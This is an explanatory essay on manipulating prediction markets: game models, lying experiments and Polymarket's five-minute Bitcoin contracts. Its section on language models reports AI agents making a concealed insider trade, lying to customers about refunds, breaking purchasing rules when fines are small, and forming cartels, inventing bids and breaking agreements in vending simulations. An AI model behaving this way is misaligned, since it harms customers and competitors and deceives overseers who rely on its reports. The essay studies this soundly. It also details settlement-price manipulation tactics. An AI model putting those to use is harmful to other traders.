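Risk aversion weakens the push in the top row and strengthens it in the other two. A trader who already expects to win makes the bet safer by pushing, so a risk-averse trader pushes harder. When the event is unlikely, a small push makes the result less predictable, so a risk-averse trader values the push less. Risk aversion therefore reliably limits how much people buy, but it doesn't always limit how hard they push once they hold contracts.

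The value of a push also depends on why the position is large. Between the second and third rows, the trader becomes more confident and holds more than twice as many contracts, but the value of a push rises by only 22.5%. If the position is instead larger because the trader tolerates more risk, with the same beliefs and price, the value of a push rises in proportion to the position. A fund with ten times an employee's risk tolerance would buy ten times as many contracts and value a push ten times as highly.

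In this model, being able to push doesn't increase a trader's equilibrium position. All the traders know that the others can push, and the price reveals the combined effect of everyone's clues and pushes. A push that raises the trader's log-odds by 0.2 also raises the market's by 0.2, so the gap between them stays the same. The earlier finding that a trader who plans to act has a reason to buy more therefore holds only if other traders haven't priced in the action.

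### When traders push in opposite directions

Every contract has a holder on each side, so if both can affect the event, they work against each other. Suppose two traders each have a risk tolerance of $10,000 and the price is 50%. One believes the chance of success is 75% and the other believes it is 25%, so they hold 10,986 contracts each, on opposite sides. If a push of size m costs $10,000 × m²/2, each trader spends about $313, and the two pushes cancel exactly, so the combined $625 has no effect on the project.

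The two traders' pushes don't cancel when the price isn't 50%. Suppose the price is 10%, the optimist believes 25%, and the pessimist believes 3.6%. Their positions are the same size as before, but the optimist now pushes by 0.15 and the pessimist by only 0.064. Together they raise the price from about 9.3% to 10%, at a total cost of $133. The optimist could have made the same change for $37 if the pessimist had done nothing.

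The optimist pushes harder because a push has more effect near an even chance, and 25% is closer to even than 3.6% is. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that with two equally risk-averse traders, the net push moves the price toward 50% but never past it. Two opposed traders in this model therefore make the event less certain, whereas a forecaster scored by the Brier rule gains by making events more certain.

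An executive who reads the price therefore learns something about the project, but opening the market also changes the project's chances. The direction of the change depends on the assumption that helping and harming the project are equally easy. Delaying a project is often easier than finishing it on time, and the pessimist could then win the contest even at a low price.

When traders bet on the same side, their efforts to influence the event add up. With linear utility and the quadratic cost used above, ten employees with 1,000 contracts each exert as much total effort as one employee with 10,000, and at a lower total cost because each makes only a small effort. Spreading a position among many people reduces total influence only if each faces a fixed deterrent, such as the risk of dismissal, that outweighs the gain on 1,000 contracts but not on 10,000.

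### Voting on an outcome after betting on it

Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, model two people who completely decide an outcome, whereas employees in a large company may each have only a slight effect on a project. In *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016), they develop the model further and apply it to markets where students predicted the ratings that they and their classmates would give an instructor. They also compare the model with Augur, a blockchain platform where reporters vote on how contracts settle and can bet on the same contracts.

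The two people, Alice and Bob, each have a private opinion of the instructor, either favourable or unfavourable. Alice always trades, and she goes first. Bob then either trades or stays out of the market. After that, both vote "up" (1) or "down" (0), and the contract pays the average of the two votes: $0, $0.50 or $1. If Bob stayed out, he votes according to his true opinion. Alice knows how likely Bob is to stay out.

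The market is of Hanson's kind, which pays each trader for improving on the previous price. It starts at 0.50. Under a quadratic rule, which uses the same squared error as the Brier score, Alice's profit from moving the price to r is

(0.5 − v)² − (r − v)²,

where v is the average vote. If she votes up instead of down, v rises by 0.5 and her profit changes by r − 0.5, whatever Bob does. She therefore votes up if she raised the price and down if she lowered it. Her opinion of the instructor has no effect on her vote once she has traded. Bob sees her trade and can work out how she will vote.

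Suppose Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob likes the instructor, so she raises the price and will vote up. If Bob trades, he can choose his vote and set the price to match the result exactly. The table shows the outcomes for three prices Alice might choose.

| Alice's price | Bob's vote | Average vote | Alice's profit | Bob's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Up | 1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
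| 0.75 | Up | 1 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| 0.90 | Down | 0.5 | −0.16 | 0.16 |

If Alice moves the price to 0.90, Bob would gain so little by agreeing with her that he does better by voting against her. If she stops at 0.75, he earns the same either way, and in equilibrium he agrees. Alice therefore stops at 0.75, Bob moves the price to 1, and both vote up. Together they earn 0.25 points, the largest profit the market can pay, and Alice gets three quarters of it. They don't need to communicate, because Bob can infer everything he needs to know from the price.

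Chakraborty and Das call this equilibrium collusive. The final price of 1 is perfectly accurate, but it gives no information about the instructor, because Bob would have voted up even if he disliked the instructor. A record of accurate prices therefore can't show that a market is free of influence, since traders who control an outcome can make it match any price.

The other kind of equilibrium appears when Bob is very likely to stay out of the market and vote honestly, which in this example means a chance above 95.4%. At 98%, Alice sets the price at about 0.87, her true expectation of the average vote. If her own opinion affects her guess about Bob's, an observer can work out her opinion from the price. Setting an informative price is risky for her, because if Bob does trade, he votes down and sets the price to 0.50, and she loses 0.135 points.

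Under the quadratic scoring rule, the informative equilibrium requires Bob to be at least 87% likely to stay out, whatever Alice thinks of his opinion. The threshold and the division of profit depend on the scoring rule, but Alice takes the larger share under all three common rules: 68% under the logarithmic, 75% under the quadratic and 78% under the spherical.

### The size of the bet and the number of voters

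The result doesn't depend on how much money a point is worth. Once Alice and Bob have traded, they lose nothing by voting against their opinions, so even a one-cent bet is enough to determine how they vote. Position size does matter if a dishonest vote harms the voter. Suppose a point is worth W dollars and Alice has moved the price to 0.75, so an "up" vote is worth 0.25W dollars to her. If she would pay $50 to avoid the harm a dishonest vote would do to her reputation or conscience, she votes dishonestly only if a point is worth more than $200.

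Alice's share of control over the outcome matters in the same way. Suppose 98 other people also vote and none of them trades. Her vote then counts for one hundredth of the outcome instead of half, so after the same trade it is worth only 0.005W. She would vote dishonestly only if a point were worth more than $10,000. Chakraborty and Das leave out large elections for this reason. However, a large enough bet can still give a trader with little control an incentive to vote dishonestly.

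Honest outsiders also make collusion less complete. Chakraborty and Das sketch a case in which Alice and Bob share the decision with voters who don't trade. If Bob is likely to trade, Alice still chooses an uninformative price, but Bob now decides whether to vote with her based on his own opinion, and his trade then reveals that opinion. Adding traders who can't vote has much less effect. Those who trade before Alice change only the price she starts from, and those who trade after Bob don't affect either person's choices.

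### Traders who move the price

Ottaviani and Sørensen's traders behave as if their own orders don't affect the price. The authors call this assumption perhaps unrealistic and make it to keep outcome influence separate from price manipulation. Back, Collin-Dufresne and colleagues (2017), in *Activism, Strategic Trading, and Liquidity*, analyse a trader who does move the price. An activist investor buys shares in a company and can then spend money and effort to change what the company is worth. With x shares at the end of trading, she chooses the share value v that maximises

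vx − C(v),

where C(v) is the cost of bringing that value about. The prices she paid for the shares don't appear, so price impact affects how many she holds but not what she does with them. The value she chooses never falls as x increases. If the cost is quadratic, the change in value is proportional to x. A negative x, a short position, gives her a reason to reduce the company's value. Back and colleagues cite hedge funds that challenged drug companies' patents in court, presumably after betting against their shares.

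The activist's position is secret, and random orders from other people help hide her purchases. Each share she owns makes her likely to do more for the company, which makes the next share worth more to her, so she buys more than an investor who can't affect the company would. Her position and her actions therefore reinforce each other, even when her buying raises the price. This doesn't happen in Ottaviani and Sørensen's market, because the price already reflects everyone's efforts to influence the outcome.

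Secrecy gives a manipulator only limited protection, because other people can guess that someone may interfere even if they don't know who. Bag and Saha (2011), in *Match-fixing under competitive odds*, model two competing bookmakers who know that a powerful gambler might bribe players. When the gambler is powerful enough, both bookmakers may offer worse odds to keep the gambler out, which earns them a profit from ordinary customers. In other cases, they compete their profits away and let the fixing happen.

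A person who sets prices may even prefer a fixed match. In *Match-Fixing in a Monopoly Betting Market*, Bag and Saha find that when a contest is fairly even, a single bookmaker may set odds that encourage a bribe. The bookmaker loses money to the corrupt gambler but earns more from ordinary customers who bet on the losing team. Dai and colleagues likewise find in their Bitcoin model that the manipulator gains at the expense of ordinary buyers, while the market maker who sells to her doesn't lose. People who set prices may therefore expect interference and not try to stop it.

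### Punishment that grows with the position

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, includes a chance of getting caught that depends on the size of the bet, which neither Ottaviani and Sørensen nor Chakraborty and Das do. The model also adds the cost of trading in large quantities. If the expected penalty and trading costs stay fixed, influence is profitable above a minimum position, as before. If each extra contract eventually adds more to these costs than to the gain, the profit from influence peaks and then falls as the position grows.

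The action in the earlier example cost $15,000 and raised the event's chance by 50 percentage points. Suppose also that larger bets attract more attention, so that a trader with N contracts faces an expected penalty of N²/400,000 dollars. Acting is then profitable only for positions between about 36,800 and 163,200 contracts. The net gain peaks at $10,000, for a position of 100,000 contracts. A trader with 200,000 contracts would lose $15,000 by acting, but would gain $85,000 if there were no penalty.

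A penalty that grows this quickly can therefore reverse the usual effect of position size. Nechepurenko doesn't estimate how quickly detection rises in any real market, so the peak could lie far above the positions that traders can build. Hanson observes in *Market Sabotage is Rare* that successful saboteurs seem to feel fairly safe from detection, which fits a model in which the expected penalty determines who acts.

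Legal risk can also keep the position small. *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (2026) describes a result by the mathematician Umut Çetin on insider trading. Without penalties, an insider keeps trading until the price matches the asset's true value, but an insider who faces penalties does better to stop before the price gets there. A trader who wants a larger position can split it among several accounts, and Nechepurenko expects some manipulators to do this when margin rules tighten. Each account then looks like a small bet, but the trader's gain from the event still depends on the total.

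## Experiments on whether larger stakes produce more cheating

In most experiments on private lying, larger stakes don't reliably produce more cheating, although people do lie more for more money when nobody can expose them. The game models imply that larger stakes would reliably produce more cheating, because they assume that traders influence an event whenever the gain exceeds the cost. Language models differ widely from one another, and few experiments have varied how much money a model's cheating would earn.

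### Students who traded on their own ratings

The experiment closest to the theory took place at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in autumn 2010. In *Instructor Rating Markets*, Chakraborty, Das and colleagues (2013) describe markets on how students would rate the instructors of ten classes. Anyone at the institute could trade, and the markets ran for five periods of about two weeks each. At the end of each period, the students in a class rated their instructor "up" (100) or "down" (0), with a neutral option (50) from the third period on. Each contract then paid the average rating in virtual currency. Chakraborty and Das later based their model of Alice and Bob on these markets.

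Some students had a lot of influence over the payout because several classes had only three to five raters. The trading site showed how many ratings had gone into each past result. In a class with five raters, a student who voted "down" instead of "up" would lower the payout by 20 units per contract. A student who had sold 100 contracts would gain 2,000 units from that vote.

The virtual currency mattered only because the traders with the highest balances could win cash prizes of $20 to $150 in a raffle. The top three accounts in each of the last three periods qualified for the $150 prize. If all nine places had the same chance, each place was worth about $17, plus smaller chances at the other prizes.

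Chakraborty and colleagues looked for groups of raters who all gave the same rating and each made at least 1,000 units by trading on it. They found one clear case. Three students who together controlled 20% of an instructor's rating sold contracts on the course, rated the instructor low, and made about 9,000 units between them. Pairs of raters made smaller profits in several other markets, but the researchers couldn't tell whether those pairs had cheated.

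For seven of the classes, the researchers also compared the market's ratings with the university's official evaluations. The correlation was 0.86, which suggests that most students rated honestly. But the comparison used averages over three periods, which would hide a few dishonest votes.

Chakraborty and Das's model offers one explanation for the honesty. It predicts collusion only when the people who decide an outcome are likely to trade on it. In the last period there were 33 active traders and at least 70 raters, so more than half of the raters weren't trading. Chakraborty and colleagues also suggest that students may not have noticed the opportunity, or may have cared more about giving accurate feedback than about winning a prize. The researchers didn't vary the stake, so the experiment doesn't show whether a prize of $15,000 would have corrupted more votes than one of $150.

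### Lying for small and large sums

Laboratory experiments on lying vary the money at stake. Typically, each participant rolls a die in private and is paid according to the number they report. Researchers can't identify individual liars, but they can tell how much lying took place from the excess of high numbers. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 experimental studies and found that people lie surprisingly little. Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021), in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, cite that paper as one of many in which the amount of lying doesn't vary with the payoff.

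Le Maux and colleagues ran an experiment with 560 people in Rennes, France. In each of 20 rounds, participants opened boxes on a screen and reported the number, from one to six, in the first box they had opened. One group earned €0.10 per point, a second earned €1 and a third earned €4, so reporting a six instead of a one was worth an extra €0.50, €5 or €20. There was no penalty for lying. The software recorded which number each person had seen, so the researchers could identify every false report.

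The best-paid group lied much less than the other two. Raising pay from the lowest level to the middle one did not have this effect. Lying became more common over the 20 rounds at every pay level.

Le Maux and colleagues explain how more money could reduce lying by letting the cost of a lie grow with the payoff. In their model, a participant who doesn't mind risk lies if

x(n − m) > k + V(xn) − b.

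Here m is the number the participant saw, n is the number they report, and x is the pay per point. k is a fixed moral aversion to lying, and V is a concern for reputation that grows with the payoff claimed. The last term, b, represents how much easier lying is for people who believe many others are doing it.

Suppose that concern for reputation takes away half the value of whatever a person claims. Reporting a one as a six then gains 5x and loses 3x in reputation, for a net benefit of 2x before the other terms. Reporting a five as a six gains only x and also loses 3x, for a net loss of 2x. Raising the pay therefore makes the big lie more tempting and the small one less so.

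A trader may have a similar concern about being known for a large, suspicious win. Suppose this adds v dollars per contract to the cost of influence. The trader then acts only if

N(D − v) > K.

In the earlier example, where D was 0.5, acting was worthwhile above 30,000 contracts. If v is $0.30, the break-even position rises to 75,000 contracts. If v is $0.50 or more, no position is large enough to make acting worthwhile. The effect resembles a penalty that grows with the position, except that the trader imposes it on themselves.

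People have no reputation to protect if nobody can find out that they lied. Researchers can arrange this by asking participants to think of a number, roll a die and say whether the two matched, since only the participant knows the answer. According to Le Maux and colleagues, Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) found that lying did increase with the payoff once participants could not be exposed as liars. A trader who uses an anonymous account and can influence an event without leaving a trace is in much the same situation.

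People also tend to lie more when more money is at stake in games where one player misleads another. Le Maux and colleagues cite several experiments that found this, and a meta-analysis by Gerlach and colleagues (2019) that found the effect in these games but not in private reporting. Le Maux and colleagues caution that a lie in such a game also changes how much one player earns relative to the other, so the results reflect attitudes to fairness as well as to lying. Cheating on an event contract also changes what one trader earns relative to another.

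Real sums don't always tempt people as theory predicts. Cohn and colleagues (2019) found that people were more likely to return a lost wallet if it contained more money. But averages like this can hide large differences between people. Le Maux and colleagues cite work by Hilbig and Thielmann (2017) suggesting that some people lie more as the payoff rises, some lie less, and others don't respond. If the first two groups were equally large and responded equally strongly, the average amount of lying would not change.

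The laboratory results probably understate how often holders of large positions would cheat, because they describe the average participant, whereas traders choose their own positions. Someone willing to cheat for $50,000 has a reason to look for an event they can influence and bet heavily on it, while an honest person does not. The experiments also involved much smaller sums. The most profitable lie in Rennes earned €20 a round, whereas the action in the earlier example was worth $50,000 to the levered trader.

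### Language models and the size of the reward

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had the language model GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulated company. Under pressure from a manager to perform, it made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasons from the manager. Okamoto, Erol and Erol note in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) that strong instructions against this behaviour reduced the deception but didn't eliminate it. The experiment did not test whether a larger profit would have made the trade more likely, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

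*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. Each model first had to show that it knew what a customer was owed, such as a refund to their card. It then dealt with the customer under a private business objective that favoured denying the refund, but was not told to lie. GPT-5.5 never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 52% to 54% of cases. The average across all models was about 25%. The experiment compared the models' behaviour with and without an incentive, but did not vary the incentive's size.

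Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, also tested whether an incentive matters at all. They had 18 mostly older models play simple games for points, choosing an action and sending the other player a message about it. A false message could win points in some versions but not in others, where every payoff was zero or the other player had already moved. The models generally misrepresented their choices more often when it could benefit them, and models that reasoned better tended to do so more.

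Few experiments have varied the amount of money at stake. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave language models dilemmas in which honesty cost between $1,000 and $100,000. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise. When the models had to answer immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, though this share tended to fall as the cost rose. Asking them to reason first made them more honest. Small changes in wording reversed many of the dishonest answers, while the honest ones were more stable.

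This is some evidence that larger sums make models less honest, but the models were advising a person about that person's money. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture what a model would do under stress.

Other comparisons gave mixed results. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) examined how deception by the model Llama-3.3-70B varied with the seriousness of the situation, which need not involve money. In two sets of tests, the model was more deceptive when the situation was more serious, but in another it was less so. In that set, the model could tell an auditor about a possible rule violation, and was more likely to do so when the violation was more serious. The authors call the overall relationship very unclear.

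Promised rewards don't affect every model in the same direction either. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) compared seven models on software work under neutral conditions, with a reward, and under pressure. Deception rose in some models and fell in others. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) varied the scarcity of resources in a simulation instead of offering money. Scarcity affected some models' behaviour less than their existing tendencies did. As with people, an average over these models could hide a strong response in a few.

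### Weighing a fine against a gain

Okamoto and colleagues varied the punishment for breaking a rule, which a trader also risks when it tries to influence an event, and kept the gain fixed. They had 12 models buy supplies for a company under a regulation that required certified vendors for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400.

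Some versions of the instructions mentioned no penalty. Others described a fine of $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit, $4,800 with a "possible" one, or $7,200 with a "likely" one. Breaking the rule is profitable under the smallest fine. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance of an audit, for example, the expected fine is only $480. The table shows how often five of the models obeyed when the instructions stated the rule as a command.

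| Model | No fine mentioned | $2,400 fine, audit unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |

Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so the small drop for DeepSeek may be chance, but the drops for Gemma and Gemini are too large for that. Gemini went back to obeying every time when the fine was large and an audit was likely. It apparently treated the rule as binding when no penalty was stated, but compared the penalty with the savings when a penalty was stated. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of daycare centres, where a fine for collecting children late led more parents to be late.

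Grok's compliance also depended on how the rule was phrased. When the instructions merely stated that the regulation existed, Grok obeyed 60% of the time with no fine mentioned and 8% of the time with the small fine. Telling Grok that another company had been fined raised compliance in the small-fine case from 8% to 92%.

A model that responds to the expected fine in this way would probably also respond to a larger gain, since both change whether breaking the rule is profitable. GPT-OSS-120B might not, because it obeyed the command at every level of fine. The experiment didn't test larger gains, as the savings were always the same. Unlike GPT-4 in the insider-trading test, the models broke the rule openly, and their stated reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96% of violations.

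### Models told to make as much money as possible

Business simulations give models much more freedom to cheat. In the best known, Vending-Bench, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model manages stock, prices and daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. The model's score is its average result over five runs.

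Several models have cheated in these simulations without being told to. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes earlier Claude models from the AI company Anthropic that formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Claude Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. But in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the later model Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

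In a test published in July 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete to make the most money. The models could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 won with a record average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. It broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

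Researchers at Harvard Business School had AI agents run a simulated vending business and told them to maximise profit for a year. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes a broad pattern of misconduct, including lying, concealment and collusion.

None of these simulations tested whether a model cheats more when it can earn more. They do show that an instruction to maximise profit can be enough to make a model cheat. This cheating is closer to influencing the outcome of a bet than misreporting a die roll is, because the models raised their balances by acting on customers, suppliers and competitors.

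The results also show a problem with selecting models by profit, since a firm that chose the model with the highest balance in the July test would have chosen Opus 5, which broke the most agreements. The test did not measure how much of Opus 5's balance came from cheating, so the model may have won for other reasons. Opus 4.8 behaved better and finished with less, but this doesn't prove that honesty lowers profit. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as many reasoning tokens as its predecessor, so the system had to condense its memory more than twice as often, which may have hurt its results.

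### From incentive to action

People and models may not take a profitable opportunity because they don't notice it, because they consider the action wrong, or because they follow a rule without calculating the profit they forgo. The payoff condition covers only the second reason, and only if enough money would overcome the moral objection. Increasing a position from 1,000 contracts to 1,000,000 won't change the behavior of an agent that would never fix an outcome. But it may give an agent that overlooked the opportunity a reason to look harder.

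A model can also cheat without weighing whether to. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) had groups of models make public promises about what they would do in a game and then choose their actions. It found that most of the models that broke promises for gain did not recognise that they were breaking them.

An agent like this could influence an event simply because doing so raised its profit, with no plan to cheat that a supervisor could find in its reasoning.

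Training might strengthen such behaviour, but the evidence so far is limited. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* also reports small training experiments on a few openly available models. Training that favoured the company's interests did not significantly increase lying, while training for honesty reduced it. Neither experiment trained a model on trading profit over a long period, which would give it many more chances to learn that influencing outcomes is profitable.

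Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. They might behave better because they expect someone to check their work, or, in a vending simulation, cheat more freely because no real customer is denied a refund. Okamoto and colleagues placed their purchasing agent in an ordinary workplace chat to make the test harder to recognise.

None of these experiments gave a model event contracts and a way to change the event. A direct test would offer the same model the same costly action many times and vary only the number of contracts it held, say from 100 to 100,000. If the model acted only when its position exceeded a certain size, a limit below that size would remove the incentive. If it acted equally often at every size, a limit would reduce its profit from cheating but not how often it cheated.

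## Polymarket's short Bitcoin contracts as a natural experiment

On February 12, 2026, Polymarket opened trading in its five-minute Bitcoin contracts, whose holders can try to influence the payout by trading Bitcoin just before the close. Dai and colleagues compared Bitcoin trading before and after the launch and found new bursts of trading in the last seconds that often changed the winning side. The bursts stopped having this effect in August 2026, when Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price.

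### How a Bitcoin trade decides the payout

Polymarket starts a new Bitcoin contract every five minutes, or 288 a day. Until August, each contract's payout depended on only two of the oracle's prices, one at its open and one at its close.

In half of the five-minute windows from February to April, Bitcoin's price moved less than 6.6 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or $66 if a Bitcoin costs $100,000. When the price is slightly below its opening level with ten seconds left, one large purchase can lift it above that level and make the "up" contracts pay. The trader can then sell the Bitcoin. In the median window, about 105,000 contracts changed hands on Polymarket, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. But to decide the outcome, a trader has to outweigh the other Bitcoin traders for only a few seconds.

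A purchase on Binance alone can move the oracle's combined price, because other traders quickly close any gap between exchanges. Binance's price differed from the oracle's by about 2.5 basis points, so a trader has to push the price past the opening price by more than that for the push to work reliably.

Economists described this scheme in futures markets long before Polymarket existed. Some futures contracts end with the delivery of goods, and a trader can manipulate these by buying up the supply that sellers need. Cash-settled contracts pay an amount based on a reference price, so a trader gains nothing by hoarding the goods. Kumar and Seppi (1990) showed that traders with no private information can still profit by taking a futures position and then trading the underlying asset to move the reference price. In their model, these profits fall to zero as the number of manipulators grows. *Manipulation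 of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts* (Pirrong, 2001) found that neither form of settlement is safer against every kind of manipulator. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2021) showed that trading to move settlement prices can leave everyone worse off. *High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry* (Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma, 2014) examined a case in which India's regulator identified suspected manipulation of the settlement price of stock futures in September 2012.

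Dai and colleagues adapt Kumar and Seppi's idea to contracts that pay all or nothing. Their manipulator buys an "up" contract, then buys Bitcoin late in the window to raise its closing price, but only if the price has moved against her. The market makers, who quote prices at which they will buy and sell Bitcoin, can't tell her late purchase from one based on news, so they raise their prices less after any late purchase. This also hurts ordinary holders of "up" contracts, because genuine buying does less to lift the closing price. In one example, ordinary buyers pay $0.50 for a contract that pays out only 47% of the time. The manipulator doesn't buy a contract in every window, because market makers would then respond even less to late purchases.

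### What a push costs and when it pays

A trader who buys Bitcoin to push up the price gets most of the money back by selling it after the close. Influencing the price therefore costs the trading fees plus the loss from buying at a price that the purchase has raised. As before, pushing the price is profitable if the position multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning exceeds this cost.

Dai and colleagues don't report what the pushes cost, but their other figures allow a rough calculation. The average large burst in the last ten seconds was about $1.7 million. When such a burst went against a side with a 50% to 60% chance, the less likely side won 65% of the time, compared with 41% in ordinary windows. Suppose that buying $1.7 million of Bitcoin raises a trader's chance of winning by 24 percentage points. The table shows how the break-even position depends on the share of that money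 the trader loses by buying and reselling.

| Loss on buying and reselling | Cost of the push | Break-even position | Net gain with 8,800 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 basis points | $340 | 1,417 contracts | $1,772 |
| 5 basis points | $850 | 3,542 contracts | $1,262 |
| 10 basis points | $1,700 | 7,083 contracts | $412 |
| 15 basis points | $2,550 | 10,625 contracts | −$438 |

The last column uses 8,800 contracts because that was roughly the average combined position, in windows with an upward push, of the wallets (blockchain accounts) that Dai and colleagues identify as manipulators. If ten unconnected people each held a tenth of those contracts, none would gain enough to pay for even the cheapest push in the table. Each would prefer that somebody else paid, since a push benefits everyone on the winning side.

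### Bursts of trading before the close

The study divides its main sample into three periods. From July 1 to October 8, 2025, Polymarket had none of these short Bitcoin contracts. From October 9 to February 11 it had fifteen-minute contracts and, after the first few days, four-hour ones. From February 12 to April 8, 2026, the five-minute contract traded as well. Dai and colleagues split every five-minute window into ten-second intervals and compared the last interval with the first 250 seconds. They then checked whether the difference had grown since the first period.

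After the launch, net order flow on Binance in the last ten seconds of the window rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the window. Net order flow is the difference between the amounts bought and sold by traders who accept the available price, so a large value means that most of this trading pushed the price one way. Price movements in those seconds grew by 15%. About a tenth of the final movement reversed in the next ten seconds, which had not happened before the launch. Price movements caused by news usually last, so the reversal suggests that some of the new trading carried no information.

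Because something else could have changed in the Bitcoin market in February, Dai and colleagues also compared windows within the third period. In about 6% of them, the "up" contract still cost between $0.40 and $0.60 ten seconds before the close, so a small push to Bitcoin's price could decide the result. Closing order flow, measured relative to order flow earlier in the window, was about 3.9 times as high in these near-even windows as in the rest. The price reversal was also larger, at about a quarter of the final movement. Polymarket's market makers seem to have seen the danger, because they offered about 64% less depth at the close of near-even windows. A change that affected all Bitcoin trading could not easily produce this pattern.

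The researchers looked for the windows most likely to contain a deliberate push by dividing the net order flow in the last ten seconds by its typical size earlier in the same window. They labelled the tenth with the highest ratios, 1,613 windows, as manipulated. These windows were disproportionately common when Bitcoin trading is thin and a given purchase moves the price further. About 44% were on weekends, compared with 27% of normal windows.

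The bursts often overturned results that had seemed settled. A side with at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the close lost 1% of the time in normal windows, but 34% of the time when a large burst went against it. Any large burst of selling can push Bitcoin below its opening price, whatever the seller's motive, so these reversals don't show that the traders meant to change the outcome. The "large burst" label is also imprecise, because there would be a top tenth even if nobody were manipulating the price.

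### Who gained

Polymarket's trades are public, so Dai and colleagues could calculate every wallet's profit. They classified a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 across them. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified, and they gained $8.2 million in the manipulated windows. Retail traders, defined as everyone who was neither a manipulator nor a market maker, lost $7.6 million. Market makers lost the remaining $0.6 million.

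This method would find profitable "manipulators" even in a fair market. Suppose that thousands of people bet on coin tosses and a researcher picks out those who won at least $2,000 on Tuesdays. As a group, they will have made a lot of money on Tuesdays and roughly broken even on other days. The 821 wallets likewise made only $0.1 million in normal windows. That is evidence against general trading skill, but luck would produce the same result. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a trader could pass their test through luck or unrelated information. They tried 20 combinations of thresholds and found gains between $4.1 million and $10.0 million, but every combination selected wallets because they had won.

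The retail loss isn't independent evidence either. One trader's gain on a contract is another's loss, so once the researchers had set aside a group that won $8.2 million, everyone else must have lost $8.2 million. The market makers' results are more informative because the researchers identified them mainly by how they traded. On average, the market makers earned $215 in a normal window and lost $381 in a manipulated one.

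A later part of the study gives a rough idea of how much gain can come from selecting wallets by profit alone. The researchers applied the same profit rule to a new set of windows after the August change, those with the largest net order flow over the final minute. Only 184 wallets qualified, with gains of $1.1 million, compared with 921 wallets and $7.4 million under the original method in an equally long period before the change. The number of windows was similar, though trading per window was over a third lower after the change. Luck and ordinary skill therefore probably explain only a minority of the earlier gains.

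Even so, the $8.2 million overstates what manipulators kept, because it leaves out Polymarket's fees and the cost of the pushes on Binance. The wallets gained an average of $5,096 per manipulated window, about 0.3% of the $1.7 million burst. If they paid for all the bursts themselves and lost more than 0.3% on them, they made no money overall.

Nobody can check whether they did pay, because the Binance records show each trade's price, size and direction but not who made it. The study therefore has no direct evidence of the same person holding contracts and pushing the price.

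### Could the bursts be hedging?

A market maker on Polymarket could produce a burst of Bitcoin trading without trying to influence the price. After selling customers many "up" contracts, it will lose money if Bitcoin rises. It can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin, and this purchase might itself push the price above the opening level.

Dai and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. When one side is almost certain to win, small movements in Bitcoin barely affect a contract's value, so a market maker has little to hedge, yet bursts overturned the expected outcome in a third of those windows. Market makers also built up their positions steadily, while the Bitcoin purchases came almost all at the end. Finally, the market makers' combined position was only about 1,350 contracts in windows with an upward push. They stood to lose about $1,400 at most, which seems far too little to justify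 buying $1.7 million of Bitcoin.

The last argument is weaker than it looks, because a textbook hedge can be larger than the observed bursts. Bitcoin's price typically moves about 2 basis points in ten seconds. If a contract has an even chance of paying out with ten seconds left, and price movements are normally distributed, each basis point changes that chance by about 19 percentage points. The value of 1,350 contracts then changes by about $260 per basis point, and hedging that takes about $2.6 million of Bitcoin.

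But few market makers would want that hedge. If buying and reselling cost 5 basis points, they would pay about $1,300 to protect a position that could lose at most $1,350. When one side has a 99% chance, the textbook hedge also shrinks to about $170,000, much less than the average burst. Hedging may explain part of the trading in near-even windows, but it's a poor explanation for the trading in windows where a near-certain outcome was overturned.

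### Longer windows

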